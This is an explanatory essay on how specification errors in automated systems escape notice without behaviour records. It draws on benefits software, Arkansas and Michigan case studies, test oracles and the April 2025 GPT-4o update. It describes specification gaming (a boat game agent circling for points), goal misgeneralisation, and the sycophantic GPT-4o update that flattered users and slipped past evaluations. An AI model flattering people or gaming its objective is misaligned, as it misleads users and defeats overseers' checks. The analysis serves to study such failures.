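# Why errors in an automated system's specification stay hidden without records of its behaviour

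## Specification errors and records: the basic ideas

People give an automated system its instructions in many forms, such as a rule in code, an objective to maximise, a written prompt or a table of settings. The system can follow these instructions exactly and still produce wrong results because they differ from what people meant. That difference is a specification error. Specification errors occur in software that decides benefit claims by fixed rules, in statistical models that learn from data, and in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. Nothing breaks when such an error takes effect, so people find it, if at all, by looking at what the system did, which usually requires records.

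### Intended, written and actual

The *intended specification* is what the makers wanted or the law required the system to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *written specification* is the rules, objective, code, prompt and settings the system actually received. The *actual behaviour* is what the system does in use, which people can know only by watching it or from records. A specification error is a difference between the intended and written specifications that makes the system do something other than what was intended.

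AI researchers call these levels the ideal, the design and the revealed specification. The names come from a 2018 blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally the mug reaches its new place within a certain time, and neither the mug nor anything else breaks. The designer might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. That formula is the design specification, and it has no term for a broken mug. If the robot sets the mug down on time and in the right spot, but hard enough to crack it, the formula deducts nothing, so only someone who looks at the mug will learn that the formula was incomplete.

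The names date from 2018, but the idea is older. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) defined a "specification fault" as one where a system does what its specification requires but its users find the result unacceptable, which shows that the specification described the system's function badly. (They reserve "error" for a wrong state inside the machine, so their "specification fault" means the same as "specification error" here.) They noted that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened, for instance from its consequences, and that calling it a failure at all may take judgement. Alexander (2018), discussing DeepMind's new terms in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, similarly wrote that the problem is not restricted to machine learning or even to software, and that machine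 learning just adds ways to run into it.

A written specification often has several layers, and its meaning can change at each one. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper on a programming language for statutes, describes how French administrative agencies build their systems. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed document in ordinary language, and programmers then turn that document into code, often without consulting the statute. If the document misreads the statute, the code can follow the document exactly and still misapply the law.

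The same paper reports a small, real specification error. French law exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits. OpenFisca, the open software project behind the state's online benefits simulator, had omitted this exemption. Merigoux and colleagues programmed the rules from scratch, and their results matched the simulator's on their test cases. They found the omission only when they inspected the OpenFisca code closely, and the project corrected it after they reported it.

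Colorado's public benefits system had the same problem on a far larger scale. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron counted more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers had put into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another gave food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes erroneous rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes or inattention.

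A specification can also go wrong by leaving something out. Citron reports that in 2005 Florida's online application for benefits had no menu option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law entitled such relatives to apply, and the online form was the only way to do it.

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) count a machine learning system's training environment, reward function and learning algorithm as parts of its written specification. They call a designer's mistake in implementing the task "misspecification". Rudner and Toner give the example of a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool to give high ratings to résumés that resembled those of people it had already hired. After several months the engineers discovered that the tool marked down résumés with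 phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome. One example, which Rudner and Toner also describe, is a boat in a racing video game that learned to circle in a harbour collecting points and never finished the race. Learned systems, unlike fixed rules, can also fail through what DeepMind (2022) calls "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system trained with a correct specification still competently pursues the wrong goal. Strictly speaking, this is not a specification error, since the fault arises between the written specification and the behaviour. But goal misgeneralisation and a specification error can look identical to someone who sees only the behaviour.

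In statistics, "misspecification" means that a model's assumed form does not fit the process behind the data, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship. This is a special case of specification error in which the written specification is an equation. The documents that AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave, often called model specifications, are one kind of written specification.

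Research agendas still treat these levels as separate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specifying and validating the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. Turning human intent into something a machine can check appears to be the least developed step. According to *The Missing Layer* (2026), it has not yet become a recognisable engineering discipline.

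### Coding slips, hardware faults and changed data

A programmer who knows the rule but types ≥ where ≤ belongs has made a coding slip. Merigoux and colleagues planted this slip in a piece of American tax law that they had turned into code, and showed it to 18 law students. Seven of the students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and two of those seven spotted the reversed sign. Coding slips can be hard to see, but a programmer who notices one recognises it as a mistake at once. With a specification error, the line matches what the programmer planned, so they have to go back to the law or the client to learn that the plan was wrong. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because code is part of the written specification, and nobody could tell from a wrong payment alone whether it came from a typing mistake or a misunderstanding.

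A hardware fault has a physical cause. For example, a cosmic ray can flip one bit in a computer's memory and change a payment of €1,500 to €2,012. Running the same case again gives the right amount, whereas a specification error in a fixed rule gives the same wrong amount every time.

A system can make wrong decisions because its input data has changed, even if its rules still match the law. For example, if the tax office starts sending yearly incomes instead of monthly ones, the benefits system will treat poor households as rich. A change in the law, however, creates a specification error in a previously correct system if parliament amends a rule and nobody updates the code, because the written specification no longer matches the intended one.

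### A cap in the wrong place

Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions a month. Each decision starts from a base amount, and households with three or more children also receive a family supplement of €240. The law caps the monthly total at €1,500, so the system should add the supplement before applying the cap. Instead, the code caps the base amount and then adds the supplement.

With B for the base amount, S for the supplement and C for the cap, the two versions are:

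- intended payment = min(B + S, C)
- actual payment = min(B, C) + S

Here "min" picks the smaller of the two values in the brackets. The table works through two households with three children each.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | €1,100 | €1,350 |
| Family supplement | €240 | €240 |
| Total before any cap | €1,340 | €1,590 |
| Payment under the law | €1,340 | €1,500 |
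| Payment by the system | €1,340 | €1,590 |
| Overpayment | €0 | €90 |

Household A gets the right amount because its total stays under the cap, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. The order matters for household B because the code compares €1,350 with the cap, cuts nothing, and then adds €240 that no later step checks.

Of the 100,000 monthly decisions, 5,000 concern households with three or more children. In 4,500 of these, the total stays within the cap and the payment is right. In the other 500, the system pays too much. The remaining 95,000 households receive no supplement, so S is zero and both formulas give the same result. The error rate is therefore 0.5% across all decisions, but 10% among households with three or more children.

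The mistake can only raise a payment, by at most the amount of the supplement. A family that receives €90 too much each month has little reason to complain, at least until the authority notices and asks for the money back. The example also assumes that the statute is clear about the order. A real statute might say only that "the benefit" may not exceed €1,500. Lawyers could then argue over whether the supplement is part of the benefit, and the outcome would determine whether the code contained an error.

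### Logs, references and replay

A *log* is a time-ordered record that a system makes of its inputs, steps and outputs as it runs. For household B, it might hold a base amount of €1,350, a cap check that changed nothing, a supplement of €240 and a payment of €1,590. These entries accurately record how the system reached a wrong decision, but none of them marks the decision as wrong.

An *audit trail* is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the developer can reconstruct and check what happened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its computer-security glossary, where an *audit log* need only be a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events. A list of payments and dates would be a log but not an audit trail, because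 nobody could work out from it how the system had reached €1,590. Citron found that the benefits systems of Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and law behind each of the small decisions the computer made along the way.

For an AI agent, the corresponding record is a *transcript*, the log of one run. It contains the agent's instructions, its messages, its tool calls and their results. Much of this passes through the *scaffold*, the software around the language model that gives it tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. A transcript can be long, and an organisation may hold thousands. *Log analysis* is the systematic reading and classification of these records, by people or by a model, to answer a stated question.

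None of these records can reveal a specification error alone, because a record contains only what happened. The reader also needs a *reference*, an independent standard to compare it with. This can be a second calculation, a human judgement or a later outcome. A caseworker who calculates household B's amount from the statute gets €1,500, which reveals the €90 error. If the caseworker instead uses the same mistaken document as the programmers, the calculation is not independent, and the result is €1,590, which matches the system's figure and leaves the error hidden.

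*Replay* is easy to confuse with such a check. An auditor replays a decision by running the recorded input through the same version of the system and seeing whether it produces the recorded output. For household B, the system returns €1,590 again. This is useful evidence against a temporary hardware fault or a doctored record, but it cannot show whether the system applied the cap correctly, because the replay applies the same rule in the same wrong order.

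A wrong rule can also be found without records of real decisions. Merigoux and colleagues found the missing French exemption this way, but they had a second version of the rules and access to the code. The claim to test is that when people lack either of these, an error like the one in the cap becomes visible only if the system records its behaviour, the record holds the right fields, and someone compares it with an independent reference.

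## Why the system and its tests give no warning

When the benefits system pays household B €1,590 instead of €1,500, the program finds all the fields it needs and completes every calculation, so it never raises an exception, the signal that a program cannot continue. It writes the amount to the payment file and moves on to the next household.

The result also has the right form, a positive amount in euros and cents, so the bank accepts it. It is plausible too, at only 6% above the legal maximum. A check that holds back payments above €5,000 would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would let €1,590 through. The operations team monitors whether the server is running, how fast it responds and how many requests fail. Those figures stay normal because the wrong formula doesn't slow the server or make requests fail.

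The budget does little to reveal the mistake either. If each of the 500 affected households gets €90 too much, the authority overspends by €45,000 a month, an average of 45 cents per decision. If the mistake has been in the code from the start, it causes no jump in the total, and the authority has no correct month to compare it with.

### The test oracle problem

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Software engineers call whatever decides if the output is right a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Researchers have spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, according to the paper, but none of those advances supplies the expected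 answers. For example, a tool can generate a million test households without anyone knowing what each should receive.

Put simply, an oracle D, as Barr and colleagues define it, takes an input and the program's output and returns true if the pair is acceptable. They also imagine a "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right answer, though they concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a).

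Suppose the programmers who misplaced the cap also write the tests from the same document. Their oracle accepts a payment if it equals min(B, C) + S. For household B, it accepts €1,590, which is unlawful, so it is not sound. It also rejects €1,500, the lawful amount, so it is not complete. The faulty program therefore passes the tests. If someone later moves the cap to the right place, the test fails, and a programmer who trusts the tests might undo the correction.

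Even with correct expected answers, a tester can miss the error by picking the wrong households. Only 500 of the month's 100,000 decisions expose the misplaced cap, so a tester who draws 100 at random has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Drawing all 100 from households with three or more children raises the chance to almost 100%, but the tester would need a reason to choose those households.

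Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on test oracles by the source of the test verdict. The table's last column applies each source to household B.

| Source of the verdict | Publications, 1978–2012 | Verdict on €1,590 for household B |
|---|---|---|
| A formal specification | 317 | Right, if the specification has the cap in the wrong place |
| Other material, such as an earlier version of the program | 245 | Right, if the earlier version has the same mistake |
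| Obvious faults, such as a crash | 76 | No fault found |
| No automatic source, so a person has to judge | 56 | Wrong, if the person works from the statute |

Some tools use a system's past behaviour as the standard for testing it. *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) presents PANKTI, a tool that monitors a program in real use and automatically generates tests whose expected answers come from what it observed. Such tests are good at detecting when a later change alters the program's behaviour. But if the tool observes the mistaken payment of €1,590 to household B, that amount becomes the expected answer, and the tests will fail if someone later corrects it. The answer keys of AI benchmarks can also contain mistakes.

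*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) concerns a service that applies medical rules to data and returns pass, fail, warning or not applied. When testers give the service a randomly generated input, it is unclear which result is correct, and no crash or error message settles it. The paper suggests comparing each version with the previous one or with a separate reference implementation. It also suggests asking a large language model whether a result is right, because the model has probably learned from medical texts and regulations. Comparing versions only shows whether the results have changed. The other two methods can expose a specification error if the reference implementation or the model does not rely on the same misreading of the rules.

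The paper's remaining suggestion is to test relationships between results, which engineers call *metamorphic testing*. One such rule is that a higher base amount should never lower the payment. The right and wrong formulas both satisfy it, so testing it would not show whether the cap is applied correctly. A better rule is that once a household's total has passed €1,500, a higher base amount should not change the payment. The faulty program breaks this rule, because raising the base amount from €1,350 to €1,400 raises the payment from €1,590 to €1,640. Testers can use this rule without knowing any household's correct payment, as long as someone knows that the cap applies to the total.

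Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source when no automatic method is adequate. A caseworker may know things that no document contains, such as how the authority has always read the statute. However, people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper on tests that language models write, calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, since one engineer's or user's may differ from another's. It still assumes agreement in order to state its definitions. In a benefits authority, reaching that agreement is the hard part if the statute is vague about what "the benefit" includes.

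### Proofs of correctness

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input. For the benefits program, engineers could prove that the payment equals min(B, C) + S for all base amounts and supplements. The theorem would be true, but Household B would still get €90 too much, because the proof only shows that the code matches the written specification. The intended specification may exist only in the wording of a statute or in someone's head, and the proof cannot check the code against that. Formal verification also needs a written specification to start from, and Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners do not often write specifications at all, let alone formal ones.

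Tests and proofs both work well against coding slips. If the programmer planned the right comparison but typed ≥ instead of ≤, a test with a value above or below the limit will probably fail, and a proof certainly will. Tests also catch crashes and changes that break something that used to work. Proofs can cover combinations of circumstances so rare that no tester would think of them.

Formal methods can also catch specification errors when the property being checked comes from a source other than the design document. A lawyer might supply a sentence from the statute, "no household receives more than €1,500". An engineer who tries to prove that the system obeys this rule will fail, and many verification tools will then produce a counterexample, perhaps a household like B. Writing a formal specification can also raise the right question early, because the engineer has to decide whether the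 cap applies before or after the supplement is added, and may ask a lawyer. But checking the €1,500 limit would not reveal a supplement that was €20 too low, because the payments would all stay under the cap.

### What an average hides

An error rate of 0.5% gives the faulty benefits system an accuracy of 99.5%, where accuracy means the share of payments that match the law. The figure looks good because households with three or more children carry so little weight in it:

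0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 90% = 99.5%

If all of a system's errors fall within one group of cases, its overall error rate is the group's share of all cases multiplied by the error rate within the group. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a high error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the cases, a system that gets all of them wrong and the rest right still meets a contract that requires 99% accuracy.

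Breaking down the average accuracy helps only if someone chooses the right groups. If large families are spread evenly across the country, every region will show about 99.5%. Grouping by number of children lowers the figure for large families to 90%. The system gets all 500 large families whose total exceeds the cap wrong, so its accuracy for them is 0%, but only someone who already suspected the cap would be likely to separate them out. Even the 99.5% figure depends on somebody knowing the lawful amounts, because the system scores 100% when checked against its own written rule.

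### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) began to use an algorithm to decide how much help at home to give elderly and disabled people in ARChoices, a Medicaid programme meant to keep people out of nursing homes. According to DHS's *Court Ordered Information*, the federal authorities had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours of care.

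Until then, a nurse had decided the number of hours. Afterwards, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm used answers from the assessment to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. This account comes from *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the law firm that fought the cuts.

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bed-ridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. After an assessment in February 2016, her weekly hours of care were due to fall from 46 to 35. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was due to drop from 56 hours to 32. Both sued, but Ledgerwood won an administrative appeal in June and dropped out of the case. A federal court tried Jacobs's claim from 26 to 28 October 2016.

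Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who had invented the algorithm, gave evidence. During the trial he found that the state's software was faulty and had put Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a press release from her lawyers. The software had been in use for almost ten months. The figure of 35 hours did not look like a malfunction because it was the figure for the group in which the software had put her. The error came out because Fries worked from the same assessment and got a different result.

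In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claim that the state had not given proper notice of the change, and for the state on her claim that its standards were too unclear. The lawsuit was not about the software, and the judgment does not mention the error.

During the litigation, advocates discovered that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). The vendor admitted that it had made a mistake in coding cerebral palsy. It is less clear whether omitting diabetes was a mistake. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that left diabetes out and believed that this was correct, and Fries later denied that the omission was an error. Whether it was depends on which version DHS had meant to use.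 The division's director and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas.

DHS also told the court that it kept no regular statistics on how many people lost hours. A review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, but the department gave no figures on the size of the cuts or on who had lost most. Kevin De Liban, one of Jacobs's lawyers, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected the size of the cuts either. Because almost half of all beneficiaries lost hours, a cut caused by a software error was hard to tell from the rest.

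Seven beneficiaries, including Ledgerwood, sued in a state court in January 2017. They had lost 43% of their care on average, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). In May 2018 that court, again citing inadequate notice, barred the state from using the algorithm to allocate hours until it had adopted the rule properly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

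An expert can work out the right category for Jacobs, but a personal question put to a chatbot may have no single correct answer. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that many desirable properties are difficult to specify formally, and cites an argument that the only possible oracle, or judge of whether an output is correct, is the end user. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on users' reactions to test an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, but those reactions were misleading.

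The update made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals and their relative weights are therefore part of the written specification. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's published Model Spec already explicitly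 discouraged sycophancy, but the reward signals encouraged it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences between answers and usage, generally looked good too. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users and direct harm. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance.

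Thumbs-up ratings helped to train the model and, in the A/B tests, to decide whether the training had worked. If users reward flattery, both steps favour it, and a better set of questions would not have fixed this. The benefits programmers' tests have a similar weakness, since they pass the programmers' own misplaced cap.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and spend time with each model before launch, said that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched it on the strength of users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) considers this the biggest miss, because the company gave automated evaluations and A/B tests priority over its testers' judgment. Although the testers' vague impressions were weak grounds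 for stopping a launch, they came from comparing the model with what OpenAI wanted, while the A/B tests measured what users liked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained that the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The complaints brought a quick response here because a huge number of people could see the fault in their own conversations.

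In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests, more checks against the Model Spec and, in some cases, an early trial phase for volunteers. The sycophancy evaluations address a fault OpenAI had just found, but the greater weight given to testers' judgement probably matters more for faults that nobody has identified yet.

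### Properties without a record and properties without a measurement

Suppose someone at the benefits authority begins to suspect that large families get too much. If the system has recorded only dates and amounts, nobody can tell which payments went to large families, so the authority has to start recording the number of children and wait for new decisions. If the log already contains the number of children, the base amount and the supplement, an analyst can check every month since the launch in an afternoon. Until someone has the suspicion, the authority's monthly reports look the same whichever of these records the system keeps.

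Arkansas had both problems. DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set the hours for each group, so nobody could check whether those hours had ever matched people's needs. The assessments did record diagnoses, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, so DHS could have compared the cuts for people with and without each condition. A much larger cut among people with cerebral palsy would have been a reason to check the code, though not proof of an error.

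OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but it had no evaluation that measured sycophancy before the launch. Every offline evaluation makes the model write answers, so scoring those answers for flattery would have revealed the problem. Thumbs-up counts and usage figures do not show it, because a satisfied user may have received good advice or just a compliment.

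## Why complaints come late and miss most errors

When neither a system nor its tests reveal an error, complaints may be the only signal left, but they are a weak one, because a lot has to happen before an organisation learns from one person's bad experience that its rule is wrong. Users' complaints helped to end the GPT-4o update within days. In Michigan, however, a computer system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, mostly wrongly, and the state let this go on for almost two years. Some of the accused faced demands for more than $30,000, but few appealed.

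### From a wrong payment to a useful complaint

Few of the 500 households affected by the misplaced cap in the benefits system will object, because it gives them too much money. Suppose instead that another mistake costs the same households €90 a month, which gives them a reason to complain. The table shows how many would reach each step from the wrong payment to a complaint that a caseworker accepts. The percentages are invented.

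| What has to happen | Share who pass this step | Households left |
|---|---|---|
| The family notices that the payment is low | 50% | 250 |
| It suspects the system and not its own paperwork | 40% | 100 |
| It works out the right amount | 40% | 40 |
| It complains | 25% | 10 |
| A caseworker believes it | 50% | 5 |

Multiplying the first four of these shares leaves 2% of the families, even though no single share is absurdly low. A family that has just started claiming has no earlier payment for comparison. Others see their payment drop and assume they filled in a form wrongly. Working out the right amount means reading the statute or finding someone who has. Ethel Jacobs's lawyers in Arkansas knew how many hours of care she stood to lose, but they did not learn until the trial that the software had put her in the wrong group.

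Even when a family complains, the caseworker may tell them that everything is in order, because the easiest way to check the complaint is to rerun the calculation, which returns the same wrong amount.

The five families who get this far will probably speak to five different caseworkers, each of whom corrects one payment and closes the file. To find the rule behind the payments, someone has to compare the five cases and notice that all the families are large. Organisations are not much better than families at noticing a problem, and some with their own security staff have failed to notice AI agents in their systems.

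### Ten complaints among 3,000

Suppose the authority receives an average of 3,000 complaints a month, about everything from late payments to rude staff. If complaints arrive independently of each other, the standard deviation of the monthly total is about the square root of the average, here √3,000 ≈ 55. The total will be within 55 of the average in about two months out of three, so ten extra complaints would be too few to distinguish from normal variation.

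The monthly total would rise by two standard deviations, about 110 complaints, only if 22% of the affected households complained in the same month. Over n months, the extra complaints add up to 10n while the standard deviation grows to 55√n, so their ratio is about 0.18√n and takes 120 months, or ten years, to reach two. This is optimistic because it assumes that ten new families complain every month, when the authority is mostly paying the same families as before. Real complaints also cluster after holidays, press reports and changes in the law, which makes the total vary more.

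Extra complaints caused by an error are easier to detect if the authority records the cause of each complaint and the type of household. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 complaints are about the amount of a payment, and that 15 of those normally come from households with three or more children. The standard deviation of that count is about four. Ten extra complaints would raise it from 15 to 25, which is 2.6 standard deviations above normal, and a second month like it would make chance an unlikely explanation.

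Sorting complaints this way produces false alarms. With 20 causes and 20 household types, there are 400 combinations to watch, and around ten of them will exceed two standard deviations every month by chance. Someone has to look into all of them. The sorting also works only if the categories fit the mistake.

### How few people appeal

American health insurance gives an idea of how rarely people contest a decision, even when money is at stake and they have a legal right to appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and consumers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and overturned the rest.

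Not all of these denials are errors, let alone specification errors. Many have an ordinary explanation, such as a duplicate claim or a missing document. The low rate is also measured per claim, not per person. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year said they had filed a formal appeal.

Part of the reason is that many people don't know they have a right to appeal. Only 40% of the people in that survey, and 34% of those with Marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. KFF counted at least 5,881 of these external appeals in 2024, only about 4% of the cases in which the insurer had rejected the first appeal.

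Applying the success rate to all 85 million denials, which would give almost 29 million wrongly refused claims, would be a mistake because people choose which denials to contest. They are more likely to appeal if the bill is large, if a doctor supports them or if they expect to win, so appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest. However, some of the clearest mistakes never reach the appeal stage because a doctor's office corrects the claim, resubmits it and gets it paid, and KFF's figures do not count these as denials. Nobody can tell from the appeals alone how these effects balance out, but reviewing a random sample of decisions avoids the problem.

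The insurer also decides the first appeal. If its staff share the misreading of the policy built into its software, they will uphold the denial, which will make the wrong rule look correct.

Grouping the cases is also hard. Insurers put 36% of the reasons for in-network denials under "other" and do not report which services they refused, so someone who suspected that an insurer's software was wrongly rejecting one type of scan could not use these data to check.

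### Fraud findings in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. The fullest account of how it worked comes from *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five of the accused.

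MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said about their eligibility, and sent claimants a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had agreed to electronic messages, or 14 if they used paper. If no answer came in time, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then sent the notices, demanded repayment with a penalty of two to four times the sum, and could go on to seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

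Michigan's law on benefit fraud covered false statements that a person knew to be false, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017), a briefing for the state legislature. MiDAS could not tell whether a person had known, so it used the person's silence as a substitute. FAST Enterprises, the company that coded the system, took the decision rules from the agency, and an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled them. The code therefore did what the agency had asked for, but the agency's rules differed from the law. This difference was not entirely an oversight, since a consultant had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, though the same consultant had also recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions.

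Another rule produced false discrepancies. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $6,500, which the agency averages to $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have been working while claiming benefits. Averaged wages were a reason in 72% of a batch of 6,872 findings that the agency later overturned, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

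The process made it hard to complain. The questionnaire did not warn people that silence would count as fraud, although the consultant had advised the agency to make that clear, and it gave no facts about the accusation. The later notices did not explain why the agency thought the misstatement was deliberate. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but because of errors in notifying them, many learned of the finding only after the deadline. People accused of fraud also could not use the state programme that helped claimants with their cases.

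The agency sent its letters to Kristen Mendyk's old address after she had moved. It demanded $32,748 in February 2014 and took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages over about the next two years. She said she did not learn of the fraud findings until she tried to claim benefits again in 2017. However, she had misreported her wages, which she said was a mistake, and she accepted that she was responsible for keeping her address up to date. She also signed a settlement admitting fraud. Another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She had received the notices in her online account but was no longer claiming benefits and did not read them.

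The appeals that people did file were strong evidence of errors. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that the state's auditor general found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals against the computer's fraud findings had ended with the finding affirmed. The agency had already switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing the flaws. An advocate hears from many people with the same problem, so he can group their complaints in a way that a single claimant cannot. Lawsuits, along with pressure from Sander Levin, a member of Congress, led the state to review decisions that nobody had appealed.

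The best-known result of that review is an error rate of 93%. The Associated Press (2017), citing Levin, reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a union newspaper, reports that 20,965 of these involved no fraud. The agency's announcements confirm that it reviewed more than 20,000 automatic decisions in 2016, and its director repeated the 93% figure in a letter to the auditor general's office (Dale, 2023).

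That figure covers only the first batch of cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results. The agency reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator was involved, but still very high, perhaps because staff worked from the same decision rules.

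In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. The system had often identified the overpayment correctly but wrongly treated it as intentional, which led to the penalty.

According to the same announcement, 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. With the 62,784 others, that makes 67,739 fraud findings, of which about 7% led to a decided appeal. This is a far higher share than in health insurance, as one would expect with such penalties. But an agency that took silence as acceptance would have been wrong about most of the remaining 93%. The agency could find this out in 2017 only because it still had the cases on file.

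Michigan changed the law in 2017. The agency must now check other official records for a current address before it sends a fraud finding, and people have three years instead of one to ask for a fraud case to be reopened for good cause. The change did not settle whether the original procedures were unlawful. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. A $20 million settlement followed in 2024 (University of Michigan STPP, 2024), nearly nine years after the automatic findings stopped.

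### False matches at Rite Aid

People can also be sure a decision is wrong without knowing that a system made it. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it had suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When a camera image resembled a face in the company's database, the system alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them or tell them to leave.

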